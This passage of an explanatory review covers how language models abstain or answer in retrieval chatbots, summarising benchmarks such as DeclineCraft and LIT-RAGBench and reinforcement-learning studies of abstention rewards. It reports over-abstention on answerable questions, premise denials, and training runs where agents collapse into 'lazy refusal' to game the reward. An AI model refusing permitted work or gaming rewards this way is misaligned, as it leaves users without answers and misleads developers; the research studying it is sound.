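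- Answer accuracy is the average mark on those 700 questions. Three other models act as judges and give 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one, and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention.

A chatbot that always said "I don't know" would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the other two.

### Abstaining and denying the premise

When asked about copper horse armor, Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the passages listed only the other four kinds and that it would need to know whether a copper one existed. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and so would provide 0 points, then gave the value for gold. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had no documents, answered 8.

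Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention. Qwen's is a premise denial, which asserts that something in the question doesn't exist when the model's sources merely don't mention it.

Qwen's denial that the item exists misleads a player who has it. Similarly, a benefits chatbot that denied that a new payment existed because its pages were a month old would do more harm than one that said it had no information. One could still defend Qwen, since the item didn't exist when the documents were written and nothing in the prompt warned the models that the game might have changed. The researchers didn't test such a warning, but it might well help, and a developer can easily add the date of the knowledge base to the instructions.

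Whether a study counts premise denials as abstentions can change which model looks more cautious. With one search, Cohere's Command A abstained correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions, and the Qwen3.5 models on 35.1%. If premise denials counted as abstentions, the figures would be 72.0% and 73.9%.

### One search helped and further searches hurt

Thirteen of the 27 models can run with or without reasoning. The researchers tested those models both ways, which makes 40 configurations. In the single-search condition, the model received the five best passages. In the repeated-search condition, the model first judged whether those five were enough. If it decided they weren't, it could write follow-up queries and receive more passages, for up to two further rounds. These are the averages:

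| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: correct abstention | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: premise denial | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: attempted answer | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answer accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations compared with no search. Further rounds significantly lowered it in 30 configurations compared with one search. No configuration changed significantly in the opposite direction in either comparison. The "mean 46.4%" beside the second result in the paper's abstract is the level after the further rounds, 10 percentage points lower than after one search.

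The first result is unusual because the models became better at declining and also attempted more of the questions they could answer. Retrieved passages probably make missing information easier to detect, such as the absence of a fifth kind of horse armor when the passages describe four. Part of the gain may come from the prompt's wording, which changed when retrieval was added. Without documents, the models had to refuse with "I do not know the answer", while with documents the refusal could refer to "the provided context" as the reason.

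GPT-OSS 120B's answers about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off, suggest what goes wrong in later rounds. The player asked what types of Sulfur Cube there are. Answering from memory, the model invented three types. After one search, it correctly abstained. After further searches, it found the page on the Magma Cube, an older creature. It then claimed that people sometimes call the Magma Cube a Sulfur Cube, and listed the Magma Cube's three sizes.

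The extra rounds are worthwhile only if few questions can't be answered from the documents. If a half mark counts as half a correct answer and half a wrong one, and a premise denial does as much harm as any other wrong answer, the extra rounds add about 0.8 correct answers and remove about 0.2 wrong ones per 100 answerable questions, but add 10 wrong answers per 100 unanswerable ones. When a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the extra rounds lower the score once more than about 9% of questions are unanswerable. When a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is about 4.5%, and many public chatbots probably receive a higher share of unanswerable questions than that.

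### More passages, better search and longer questions

The repeated searches also gave the models more text to read, which seems to account for some of the drop. Across 11 models, correct abstention averaged 56.8% with five passages, 51.7% with ten passages from one search, and 44.9% with repeated searching. However, the experiment can't separate the effects of the follow-up queries, the added passages and the step in which the model judges its own evidence.

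Eight models also ran with several other numbers of passages:

| Passages from one search | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 52.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 49.9% | 72.2% |

Going from one passage to three is clearly a good trade for most chatbots. Going from five to ten raises accuracy by 1.8 points but lowers correct abstention by 2.5 points, a much worse trade if wrong answers are harmful. A developer who raises the passage limit to fix a false "not found", as Microsoft suggests, should also retest the questions the chatbot should decline. Accuracy kept rising up to ten passages, whereas it peaked at three in Muthyam's test. This supports the view that Muthyam's result came from a small, old model.

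Better search involved a similar tradeoff between accuracy and correct abstention. The default method combined keyword search with embedding search. Adding a model that rewrites the question into several queries, and another that reorders the results, lowered correct abstention from 54.7% to 49.8% on average and raised accuracy from 70.1% to 71.4%. Correct abstention fell for all 12 models in this test, but only 3 of the 60 comparisons between the default and another search method were statistically significant. The models also received the same passages, so a quirk in those passages could have affected all 12 in the same way. Plain keyword search gave the highest correct abstention, at 59.4%, but its accuracy was only 65.7%.

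The scenarios made abstention harder too. When the researchers removed them and asked only the final question, correct abstention rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, with increases for all 10 models tested. A scenario about riding a horse brings in passages about horses, which make an answer look better supported than it is. Real users often explain their situation first, so a test set of short questions will probably overstate how well a chatbot declines to answer in use.

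### Reasoning before answering

Without search, turning on reasoning lowered correct abstention by an average of 14 points, a drop that was significant for 8 of the 13 models. Slightly more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. Longer reasoning apparently tends to end in a denial that the subject of the question, such as copper horse armor, exists. If premise denials counted as abstentions, the average drop would disappear.

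With one search, reasoning barely changed the average rate of correct abstention because gains in some models offset losses in others. The rate rose by an average of 11.6 points for the six Qwen3 models and fell by the same amount for the other seven. Qwen3 8B went from 35.0% to 63.4%, while Gemma 4 31B went from 83.3% to 65.0%. Answer accuracy rose by an average of 3.4 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show why a developer might still want reasoning. Without it, the model abstained correctly on 87.7% of unanswerable questions, the highest rate among the 40 configurations, but attempted only 78.7% of answerable ones. For example, it abstained when asked what creature frightens cave spiders, although the top passage contained the answer, armadillos. With reasoning, it attempted 96.0% of answerable questions and its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 69.7%, but correct abstention fell to 73.7%.

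All these results come from one well-kept game wiki, and the models that wrote the questions and graded the replies may be biased. The automatic labels for abstention, denial and attempted answer seem reliable, since they matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of a sample of 70. The study included no Claude or GPT-6 models.

### Studies in which search reduced abstention

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% without retrieved passages to 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%.

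This doesn't contradict *DeclineCraft*, because the two studies use different questions. Joren and colleagues took theirs from ordinary benchmarks in which every question has an answer. A model should stop declining when a search finds that answer, so some of the fall in abstention is an improvement. The fall is harmful when the search finds too little. In those cases, wrong answers outnumbered abstentions, especially on questions that required several facts. In one of the three datasets, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. The researchers suggest that having any passages at all may make a model more confident.

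The proposed remedy uses the model's own estimate that its answer is correct and a smaller model's classification of whether the passages are sufficient. A simple statistical formula combines them into a risk score, and the software withholds the answer if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold the developer has chosen. At the same answer rate, this method was generally more accurate than using the model's confidence alone. The gain was more than 10 percentage points for Gemma 2 27B on one dataset, in the range where it answered the fewest questions, and more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70%. On a harder dataset, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, adding the second signal did not improve accuracy.

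The smaller model processed long material in pieces of 1,600 tokens and classified all of it as sufficient if any one piece was. It could therefore miss an answer that depended on facts in two pieces, as in the Gujarat question. The models are from 2024, and the researchers didn't compare search methods, so the gains may be larger or smaller in a current chatbot.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, from researchers at Apple and Duke University, is harder to reconcile with the Minecraft results because half of its nearly 1,200 questions have no proper answer. Some ask about the future, such as who will be US president in 2075. Others rest on a false assumption, such as how many eggs tigers lay, or leave out a necessary detail, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. Nine models answered the questions both without search and with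 up to ten Wikipedia searches.

With search, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper also reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes, not percentage points. Hermes3-3B, a small model, accounted for much of the fall in correct abstention, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight models, correct abstention fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

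The type of question probably explains most of the difference from *DeclineCraft*. The wording of a question about who will be president in 2075 is enough to show that nobody knows the answer, so searching can only add distractions. The question about copper horse armor looks ordinary, and there is little sign of a problem until the model retrieves documents that mention every kind except copper. Repeated searching lowered abstention in both studies.

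The Apple and Duke researchers also grouped the unanswerable questions by what the search happened to return. When all the relevant evidence pointed to an answer, models abstained on only 16% to 20% of the questions. When all of it indicated that the question had no answer, they abstained on 89% to 99%. The pattern makes sense, though the questions in the two groups may also differ in difficulty. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents stated what is unknown.

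A developer might therefore add pages to the knowledge base that state what it doesn't cover. When the researchers added ten such pages for every question, correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the new pages ranked too low in the search results. An organisation that knows which subjects its customers ask about could write better pages, such as one titled "We don't currently accept returns of made-to-order furniture".

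Earlier questions in a conversation also affected abstention, which a developer would miss by testing each question in a new chat. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, the model was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a series of answerable ones, while a series of unanswerable ones kept its abstention steady or slightly improved it.

Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the computing cost of each correct response but had no clear effect on correct abstention, which fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions.

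The questions came from existing benchmarks rather than real users. The grading model agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. Both abstention figures also depend on counting a response that points out a false premise as an abstention.

### What an instruction costs

An instruction is the easiest of these settings to change, and it can have a larger effect than any change to the search. In an appendix, *DeclineCraft* replaced its original prompt, which allowed models to use their own knowledge, with another benchmark's prompt, which told them to answer only from the supplied text. The test covered nine configurations of six open models, with a single retrieved passage for each question. Under the new prompt, the models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable ones, compared with 5% to 19% under the original prompt.

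Poor search caused much of that over-abstention. The single passage was the one that held the answer for only 46% of the answerable questions, so a model that followed the instruction had to decline many of the rest. The usual five passages included the right one 91% of the time. A strict instruction should therefore cause far less over-abstention in a chatbot with good search, and a developer should fix the search before deciding that the instruction is too strict.

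Milder wording did better in the *Over-Searching* experiments. The researchers tried three changes on six models with search:

| | Accuracy on answerable questions | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Told that abstaining is a valid response | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Given examples of good abstentions | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Asked to judge first whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% |

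The examples raised correct abstention by 13.2 points and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. If one question in ten is unanswerable, that trade-off is worthwhile when a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Some individual results were worse than the averages, however. For instance, telling Llama 3.3 70B that it could abstain lowered its accuracy by 5.5 points.

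Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, got more dramatic results on a much smaller test. There was no search. Instead, the test supplied hand-written passages for 50 questions, of which 10 were answerable. The other 40 called for abstention because the answer was missing, the passages contradicted each other, or the user demanded a confident answer that the passages didn't support. Hintsanen compared an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient with a separate software check, and also tried both together. These are the hallucination rates, which count nearly any answer to a question that called for abstention, whether or not it was true:

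| | Neither | Instruction | Software check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction eliminated all hallucinations from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but it also made them decline 10% of the answerable questions. That 10% is one question out of ten, so the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Similarly, the true error rate could be as high as 7% even though the models made no errors on 40 questions.

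The software check measured how often three answers agreed, whether the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, and how many of its words appeared in the passages. It blocked the answer if the three scores averaged below 0.45. It never blocked an answerable question, but it let through 7 of the 10 answers based on contradictory passages. The two GPT-4o models had consistently given one of the conflicting answers, in words taken from the documents, so their answers looked consistent and well supported.

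Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination requires both methods. The results support this only for the weakest model, since the instruction alone brought the other two to zero. On 100 further questions with no passages, the instruction led both GPT-4o models to decline every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62 and the check stopped the rest. The combined method takes about 22 model calls per question, which is hard to justify for a model that follows instructions well. Hintsanen tested one wording of the instruction and only OpenAI's models, so a developer using another model would have to repeat the test.

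### Choosing a model

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. These are some of the results from *DeclineCraft* with one search, with reasoning off for the three models where developers can switch it:

| | Correct abstention | Answerable questions attempted | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 97.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33.0% | 99.6% | 72.9% |
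| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 99.0% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 78.7% | 56.8% |

GPT-5 mini is clearly a better choice than GPT-4.1 mini because it abstained correctly more than twice as often and attempted nearly as many answerable questions. The choice between Gemma and Qwen depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Qwen is better below about 13% because it answers more accurately, and Gemma is better above that. Answer accuracy rose with model size, but correct abstention was not significantly linked to size or release date. Some developers train models specifically to abstain, which is a more direct way to change this behaviour than relying on newer releases.

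Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, measured over-abstention directly. They gave 15 models passages about invented companies, products and people, so that memory couldn't help. Of the 114 questions, 54 were answerable, and most of the other 60 were the same questions with the relevant passages removed. The models answered in Japanese and English. These are the averages for four of them:

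| | Correct abstention | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 properly declined the most unanswerable questions, but it also needlessly declined the most answerable ones. Compared with GPT-5, it properly declined two or three more of the 60 unanswerable questions and needlessly declined about ten more of the 54 answerable ones. That tradeoff would be reasonable only where a wrong answer does several times as much harm as a correct answer does good. GOV.UK Chat's app pilot used the same model, which may partly explain why it left 12% of questions unanswered, although that chatbot has its own instructions and checks.

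Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both measures, so frequent refusals don't always mean a model is careful. Itai and colleagues suggest that weaker models decline when they can't work out an answer from the evidence. Nearly all the models had trouble with large tables split across several passages, and often declined even though the evidence was there.

The benchmark has no search step, so it tests only what a model does with the passages it gets. It is also small. Claude Sonnet 4 over-abstained on 8 of 54 questions in Japanese (14.8%) and 20 of 54 in English (37.0%), although the questions were meant to be the same in both languages. A developer should therefore test a model in the language its users speak, and with more than 54 questions.

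*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested what 25 models could recall without any documents. Each question asked for a short overview of a randomly chosen person, place or thing, including three specified facts. Software first checked whether the reply matched a description of the subject. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both passed this check on 38.80% of questions, which the researchers take to mean that the two models know about equally many subjects. But Llama declined 31.20% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.00%, while Gemma declined 2.53% and hallucinated on 58.67%.

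Excluding abstentions, Llama's hallucination rate was 44% and the other model's was 60%. We would expect this difference if Llama mostly declined subjects it didn't know. But if the two models had equal knowledge, Llama would have got nearly every question it declined wrong, and such accurate abstention seems unlikely for a small model. Llama may instead have known more and declined some subjects it could have described. The results don't show which explanation is right, because the study drew new questions for each run and its check on the overview agreed with human judges only 79% of the time.

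Even in replies that passed the check, both models got about half of the three requested facts wrong.

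## Training models to decline

How readily a model abstains depends partly on its training, so a developer who runs an open model can change this by training it further. Much recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, software gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer sets the balance between answering and abstaining by choosing the reward for each outcome.

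### A reward for each outcome

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple scheme that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward, r, for declining. By the break-even rule, the model should decline when its confidence is below r. If r is 0.05, for example, it should decline only when it has less than a 5% chance of being right.

Real models don't follow this arithmetic closely, and they differ enough that a reward that works for one is a poor guide to what will work for another. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of abstention rewards on medical multiple-choice questions. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining. At 0.3, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B abstained on only 41% of the questions, and its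 wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

Part of the explanation is how a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the scores. The model attempts the same question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. Replies that end up positive become more likely, and replies that end up negative become less likely. These are the results for 16 attempts at one question:

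| Attempts | Reward for abstaining | Wrong answers | Abstentions | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 wrong, 4 abstentions | 0.05 | −0.58 | +1.73 | None |
| 12 wrong, 4 abstentions | 0.5 | −0.58 | +1.73 | None |
| 11 wrong, 4 abstentions, 1 correct | 0.05 | −0.31 | −0.10 | +3.86 |

When no attempt in a group is correct, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining encourages abstention as strongly as a reward of 0.5, because dividing by the spread of the group's rewards removes the difference. If even one attempt is correct, the 0.05 reward slightly discourages abstention. A model that starts out weak will have many groups with no correct attempt, and each of them pushes it towards declining.

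Training can push a model to decline every question, which *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the "abstention trap". Early in the training of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, most groups of attempts at the same question that could teach the model when to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In one run with a small batch size, the model soon declined everything. Every attempt then gets the same score, so none is better than average and learning stops.

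A model can also get stuck answering every question, because training can only reinforce refusals that the model sometimes produces. Gao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in the first stage of training, and the model stopped abstaining. Rewarding abstention in the second stage didn't restore the behavior.

### A search agent that stopped answering

Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent, a model that can search several times before it answers. They used Qwen2.5 7B with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each search returned five passages of about 100 words, and the agent had up to 20 turns to find an answer or reply "not enough information". The questions required facts from several articles. The agent also earned marks for citing the right passages.

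The researchers compared two starting points for reinforcement learning. In one, which they call training from scratch, the model had only its usual general training. In the other, the model first trained on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

With no reward for abstaining, the agent trained from scratch answered 49.3% of the test questions correctly and declined 1.7%. With a reward of 0.05, it declined 99.9% and answered none correctly. The agent already trained on successful searches was much more stable, declining only 23.9% and answering 48.8% correctly even with a reward of 0.2. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to "lazy refusal", since declining is far easier than carrying out a series of searches. Such a small reward was enough because of the arithmetic of GRPO.

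They also tried changing the training data instead of the reward. When they added refusals to the successful searches, the agent declined 10.9% of questions with refusals making up 10% of the examples, 13.1% at 20% and 10.7% at 30%. The first batch of refusals cut wrong answers from 47.0% to 36.6% while lowering correct answers by only half a percentage point, so Zhang and colleagues are a little harsh in counting this as a failure. But adding more refusals had little further effect, so a developer couldn't use the number of examples to choose an abstention rate.

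Mixing unanswerable questions into reinforcement learning had even less predictable results. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the agent trained from scratch declined 52.2% of the test questions, while the agent with the head start declined 1.8%.

### How hard questions silence easy ones

Collapse is worse than excessive caution about hard questions, because the model also stops answering questions it knows. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, using a scoring rule that penalized wrong answers and gave zero for abstaining. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model had to begin each reply with a token meaning either answer or refuse, which let the researchers read the exact probability of each.

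The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that weren't in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. Training on the hard questions had apparently taught it to refuse all questions. Che and colleagues used a training method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so dividing by it can't be the only cause of collapse.

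Developers usually guard against drastic changes with a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues show why this may not help. If the model answers with probability p, the push from the reward and the pull back from the KL penalty are both multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. By the end, p had fallen to 0.002% and the factor to 0.00002, so both forces had almost disappeared. In a single run, a larger model with 7 billion parameters did recover, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

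A rising average reward can hide the fact that a model has learned to decline every question. If a model averages −0.5 points per question and then stops answering, its average reward rises to zero, which looks like progress. Developers should therefore also track how often the model answers questions it is known to answer correctly.

Che and colleagues address this by having the model answer every question during training and teaching it to report its chance of being right. Software applies the confidence threshold later, when people use the model. Like Moon's threshold, it is external to the model, so the developer can change it without retraining. Among questions the 1.5B model could mostly get right, the share above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. A small added component read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the results don't show whether a model could learn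 to state it reliably in words.

### A reward that depends on the question

Zhang and colleagues keep the reward for declining but adjust it to each question. They first measure how often an agent trained without that reward gets each training question right. If this share is p (with anything below 5% counted as 5%), the reward for declining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. Lower values of γ make the agent more willing to answer. At γ = 1, declining earns 0.8 on a question the agent gets right 20% of the time and 0.2 on one it gets right 80% of the time. At γ = 0.2, these rewards fall to about 0.28 and 0.04.

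Answering is worthwhile when p is greater than the reward for declining, so the threshold is 50% for γ = 1 and about 25% for γ = 0.2. A second adjustment guards against collapse by lowering the reward for declining when the agent declines more of a batch than its success rates would predict, and raising it when the agent declines less than predicted.

The adjustments prevented collapse even from scratch, where the agent with γ = 0.2 declined 24.6% of the questions and got 45.9% right. These are the results for the agent with the head start, averaged over three test sets. The last two columns subtract 1 or 3 points for each wrong answer per 100 questions:

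| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 | −75.6 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 21.5 | −33.1 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 29.3 | 2.7 |
| Adaptive, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 25.0 | −30.8 |
| Adaptive, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 29.9 | −1.9 |

Zhang and colleagues recommend γ = 0.2. Compared with no reward for abstaining, this setting raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9% to 66.2% and reduced the number of correct answers by only 2.3 per 100 questions. It also gave about four more correct answers per 100 than the fixed reward of 0.2, with nearly the same number of wrong ones.

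The improvement mostly disappears when mistakes are penalised heavily. With a penalty of 3, the fixed reward of 0.8 scores best, and the recommended setting scores far below an agent that declines everything. Zhang and colleagues chose γ = 0.2 using a measure that combines overall accuracy with accuracy among attempted answers, which doesn't suit a service where mistakes have serious consequences. Their test questions also all have known answers, so the results don't show how well the agent recognises a question that Wikipedia can't answer.

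### Full marks for "I don't know"

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a binary retrieval-augmented reward that gives a reply 0 points if any part of it contradicts documents retrieved from the web, and 1 point otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it scores the same as a correct answer, which seems likely to produce constant refusal. The documents are used only for grading, and in the tests the model answered from memory.

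A model that only maximised this score would always decline. Chen and colleagues give two reasons why theirs didn't. First, correct answers also receive the full reward, so replacing them with refusals gains nothing. Second, the KL penalty discourages unnecessary changes, so the model can increase its reward with the least penalty by keeping answers that are usually right and replacing those that are usually wrong with refusals.

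Che and colleagues' experiment suggests that the KL penalty can't be the whole explanation. Their model made a single choice between answering and refusing, while Chen and colleagues trained their model on varied requests from real users, most of which probably called for longer replies. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if performance on any general test fell by more than 10%, which would have caught a collapse early.

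When the KL penalty was too weak, the model learned a different shortcut, writing very short, uninformative replies that had fewer chances to contain an error. Tripling the penalty fixed this. The main 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the weaker penalty and did not have this problem, so developers probably have to tune the penalty for each model.

The researchers tested that model, Qwen3 8B, on PopQA, one of the question sets Moon used, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In both tests, they told the model to say "I don't know" when unsure. The shares of correct answers below follow from the other figures they report:

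| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Declined | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |
| Accuracy among attempted answers | 22.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 60.9% |

After training, the model's accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted nearly doubled, but it gave slightly fewer correct answers in total. It had become better at choosing which questions to attempt. When the researchers told it to guess every time, its accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so it hadn't learned or forgotten many facts.

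For every 47 extra refusals on PopQA, the model gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and only two or three fewer correct ones. But most of its remaining answers were still wrong, so with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Better judgement or just more refusals

The Minecraft questions in *DeclineCraft* provide an independent test of whether training improves a model's judgement or only makes it decline more often. *DeclineCraft* compared three models trained to abstain with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained to answer only from retrieved documents. Abstain-R1 3B was trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and explain what was missing.

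| | Correct abstention | Answer accuracy | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 49.1% | 50.3% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 24.5% | 57.4% |

The Trust-Align models attempted only about 43% of the answerable questions, and their answers were about as accurate as those of the original models. They therefore showed little sign of declining the answerable questions they would have got wrong. The original 7B model scored 52.4% on the questions that Trust-Align 7B declined.

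Abstain-R1 did better, abstaining correctly on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 73.1% of the answerable ones. But much of the gain came from its prompt. With the same prompt, the original model abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training therefore raised correct abstention by 12 percentage points and lowered attempts at answerable questions by less than three.

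The researchers conclude that training moved the models along the existing trade-off between abstaining correctly and attempting answers, not beyond it. They base this on a comparison with the best combination of the two among the other models they tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, matched Abstain-R1 on correct abstention and attempted more answerable questions. This is a demanding standard for a model with 3 billion parameters, and Abstain-R1 did improve on its starting point.

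Moving a model to a different point on the same trade-off can also be useful. The original 3B model was wrong about half the time when it attempted an answerable question, so its extra answers weren't worth much. If one question in five is unanswerable, Trust-Align 3B is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A developer who can use a different model would probably do better still with Gemma 4 31B, which abstained correctly almost as often and attempted nearly all the answerable questions.

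These results agree with Zhang and colleagues' finding that large fixed rewards sharply reduced wrong answers but also eliminated many correct ones. They seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, in which most of the answers the model gave up were wrong. But *DeclineCraft* didn't test Chen and colleagues' method or the adaptive reward, and it tested its three trained models under conditions that differed from their training. Trust-Align was trained to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, while *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from memory. Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents.

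A company would face a similar mismatch if it trained a model on public trivia and then used it to answer questions about its own policies. Gao and colleagues evaluated several methods by training Llama 3.1 8B on one set of general questions and testing it on others. One older method, R-Tuning, trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it is unsure about. On multiple-choice science questions, the original model answered 81.7% correctly. After R-Tuning, it declined 87.8% of them and answered only 10.3% correctly.

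Gao and colleagues' own method transferred much better. During training, it checks whether any of the model's attempts at a question is right. If so, declining costs as much as a wrong answer, and if not, declining earns a reward. An initial stage rewards only correct answers on half of the questions, to keep the model out of the abstention trap. On biomedical questions, which weren't in the training data, these were the results:

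| | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| Fixed rewards (1, 0 and −1) | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% |

Compared with the original model, correct answers rose slightly while wrong ones fell by more than three quarters, so this improves on both counts instead of trading one for the other. The fixed rewards are still better if a wrong answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Gao and colleagues tested short questions without retrieval, so a developer would need to check that the benefit holds when the model has retrieved passages, including relevant ones that lack the answer.

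### A factuality level chosen by the user

Training normally fixes one balance between accuracy and amount of information for all users. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to adjust its answers to the minimum percentage of correct statements that the user requests. A target of 80% allows up to two false statements in ten, and the model is meant to include as much information as the target permits.

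To create the training data, the researchers asked Mistral 7B to write short biographies. GPT-4 split each one into separate facts, and Mistral estimated the probability that each fact was true. Software then deleted the facts with the lowest estimates until a target percentage of the rest agreed with Wikipedia, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced several versions of each biography, for a total of 3,302 training examples.

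Suppose a model writes a biography containing ten statements, seven of them true. In order of increasing confidence, they are two false, three true, one false and four true. Deleting the first two leaves seven true statements out of eight, which meets an 80% target. To meet a 90% target, the software has to delete the next four as well, including three true ones, which leaves four statements, all true. The amount of true information lost depends on how well the model's confidence separates true statements from false ones.

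After training, a user could add an instruction such as "Output information that you deem 90% confident." The researchers tested this on biographies of 183 other people. These are the shares that met each target:

| | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no instruction | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Untrained, with the instruction | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Trained, with the instruction | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

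The instruction didn't help the untrained model. After training, average factuality rose as the target rose, but most biographies still missed their target. One likely reason is that the software could check Wikipedia when deciding how many facts to delete, while the trained model can rely only on its own confidence.

Oddly, someone who wanted 80% would have had a better chance of getting it by setting the control to 100%, but the biography would usually have been shorter. This is because any biography that meets the 100% target also meets the 80% target.

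To measure lost information, Gong and colleagues count all the facts in a biography, right or wrong. Stricter factuality targets gave fewer facts. At about 90% actual factuality, the trained model included more facts than the untrained one, but the researchers describe the overall gap between the two as "not large". A count of correct facts would show the loss more clearly. Chen and colleagues reported one for their own method, which has no adjustable target. Their model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

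*Factuality on Demand* covers only English biographies written from memory by one small model, so a chatbot that answers from documents might do better or worse. A developer who offers users a similar control shouldn't present the percentage as a guarantee. When Gong and colleagues asked for 100%, more than three quarters of the biographies still included something Wikipedia didn't support.
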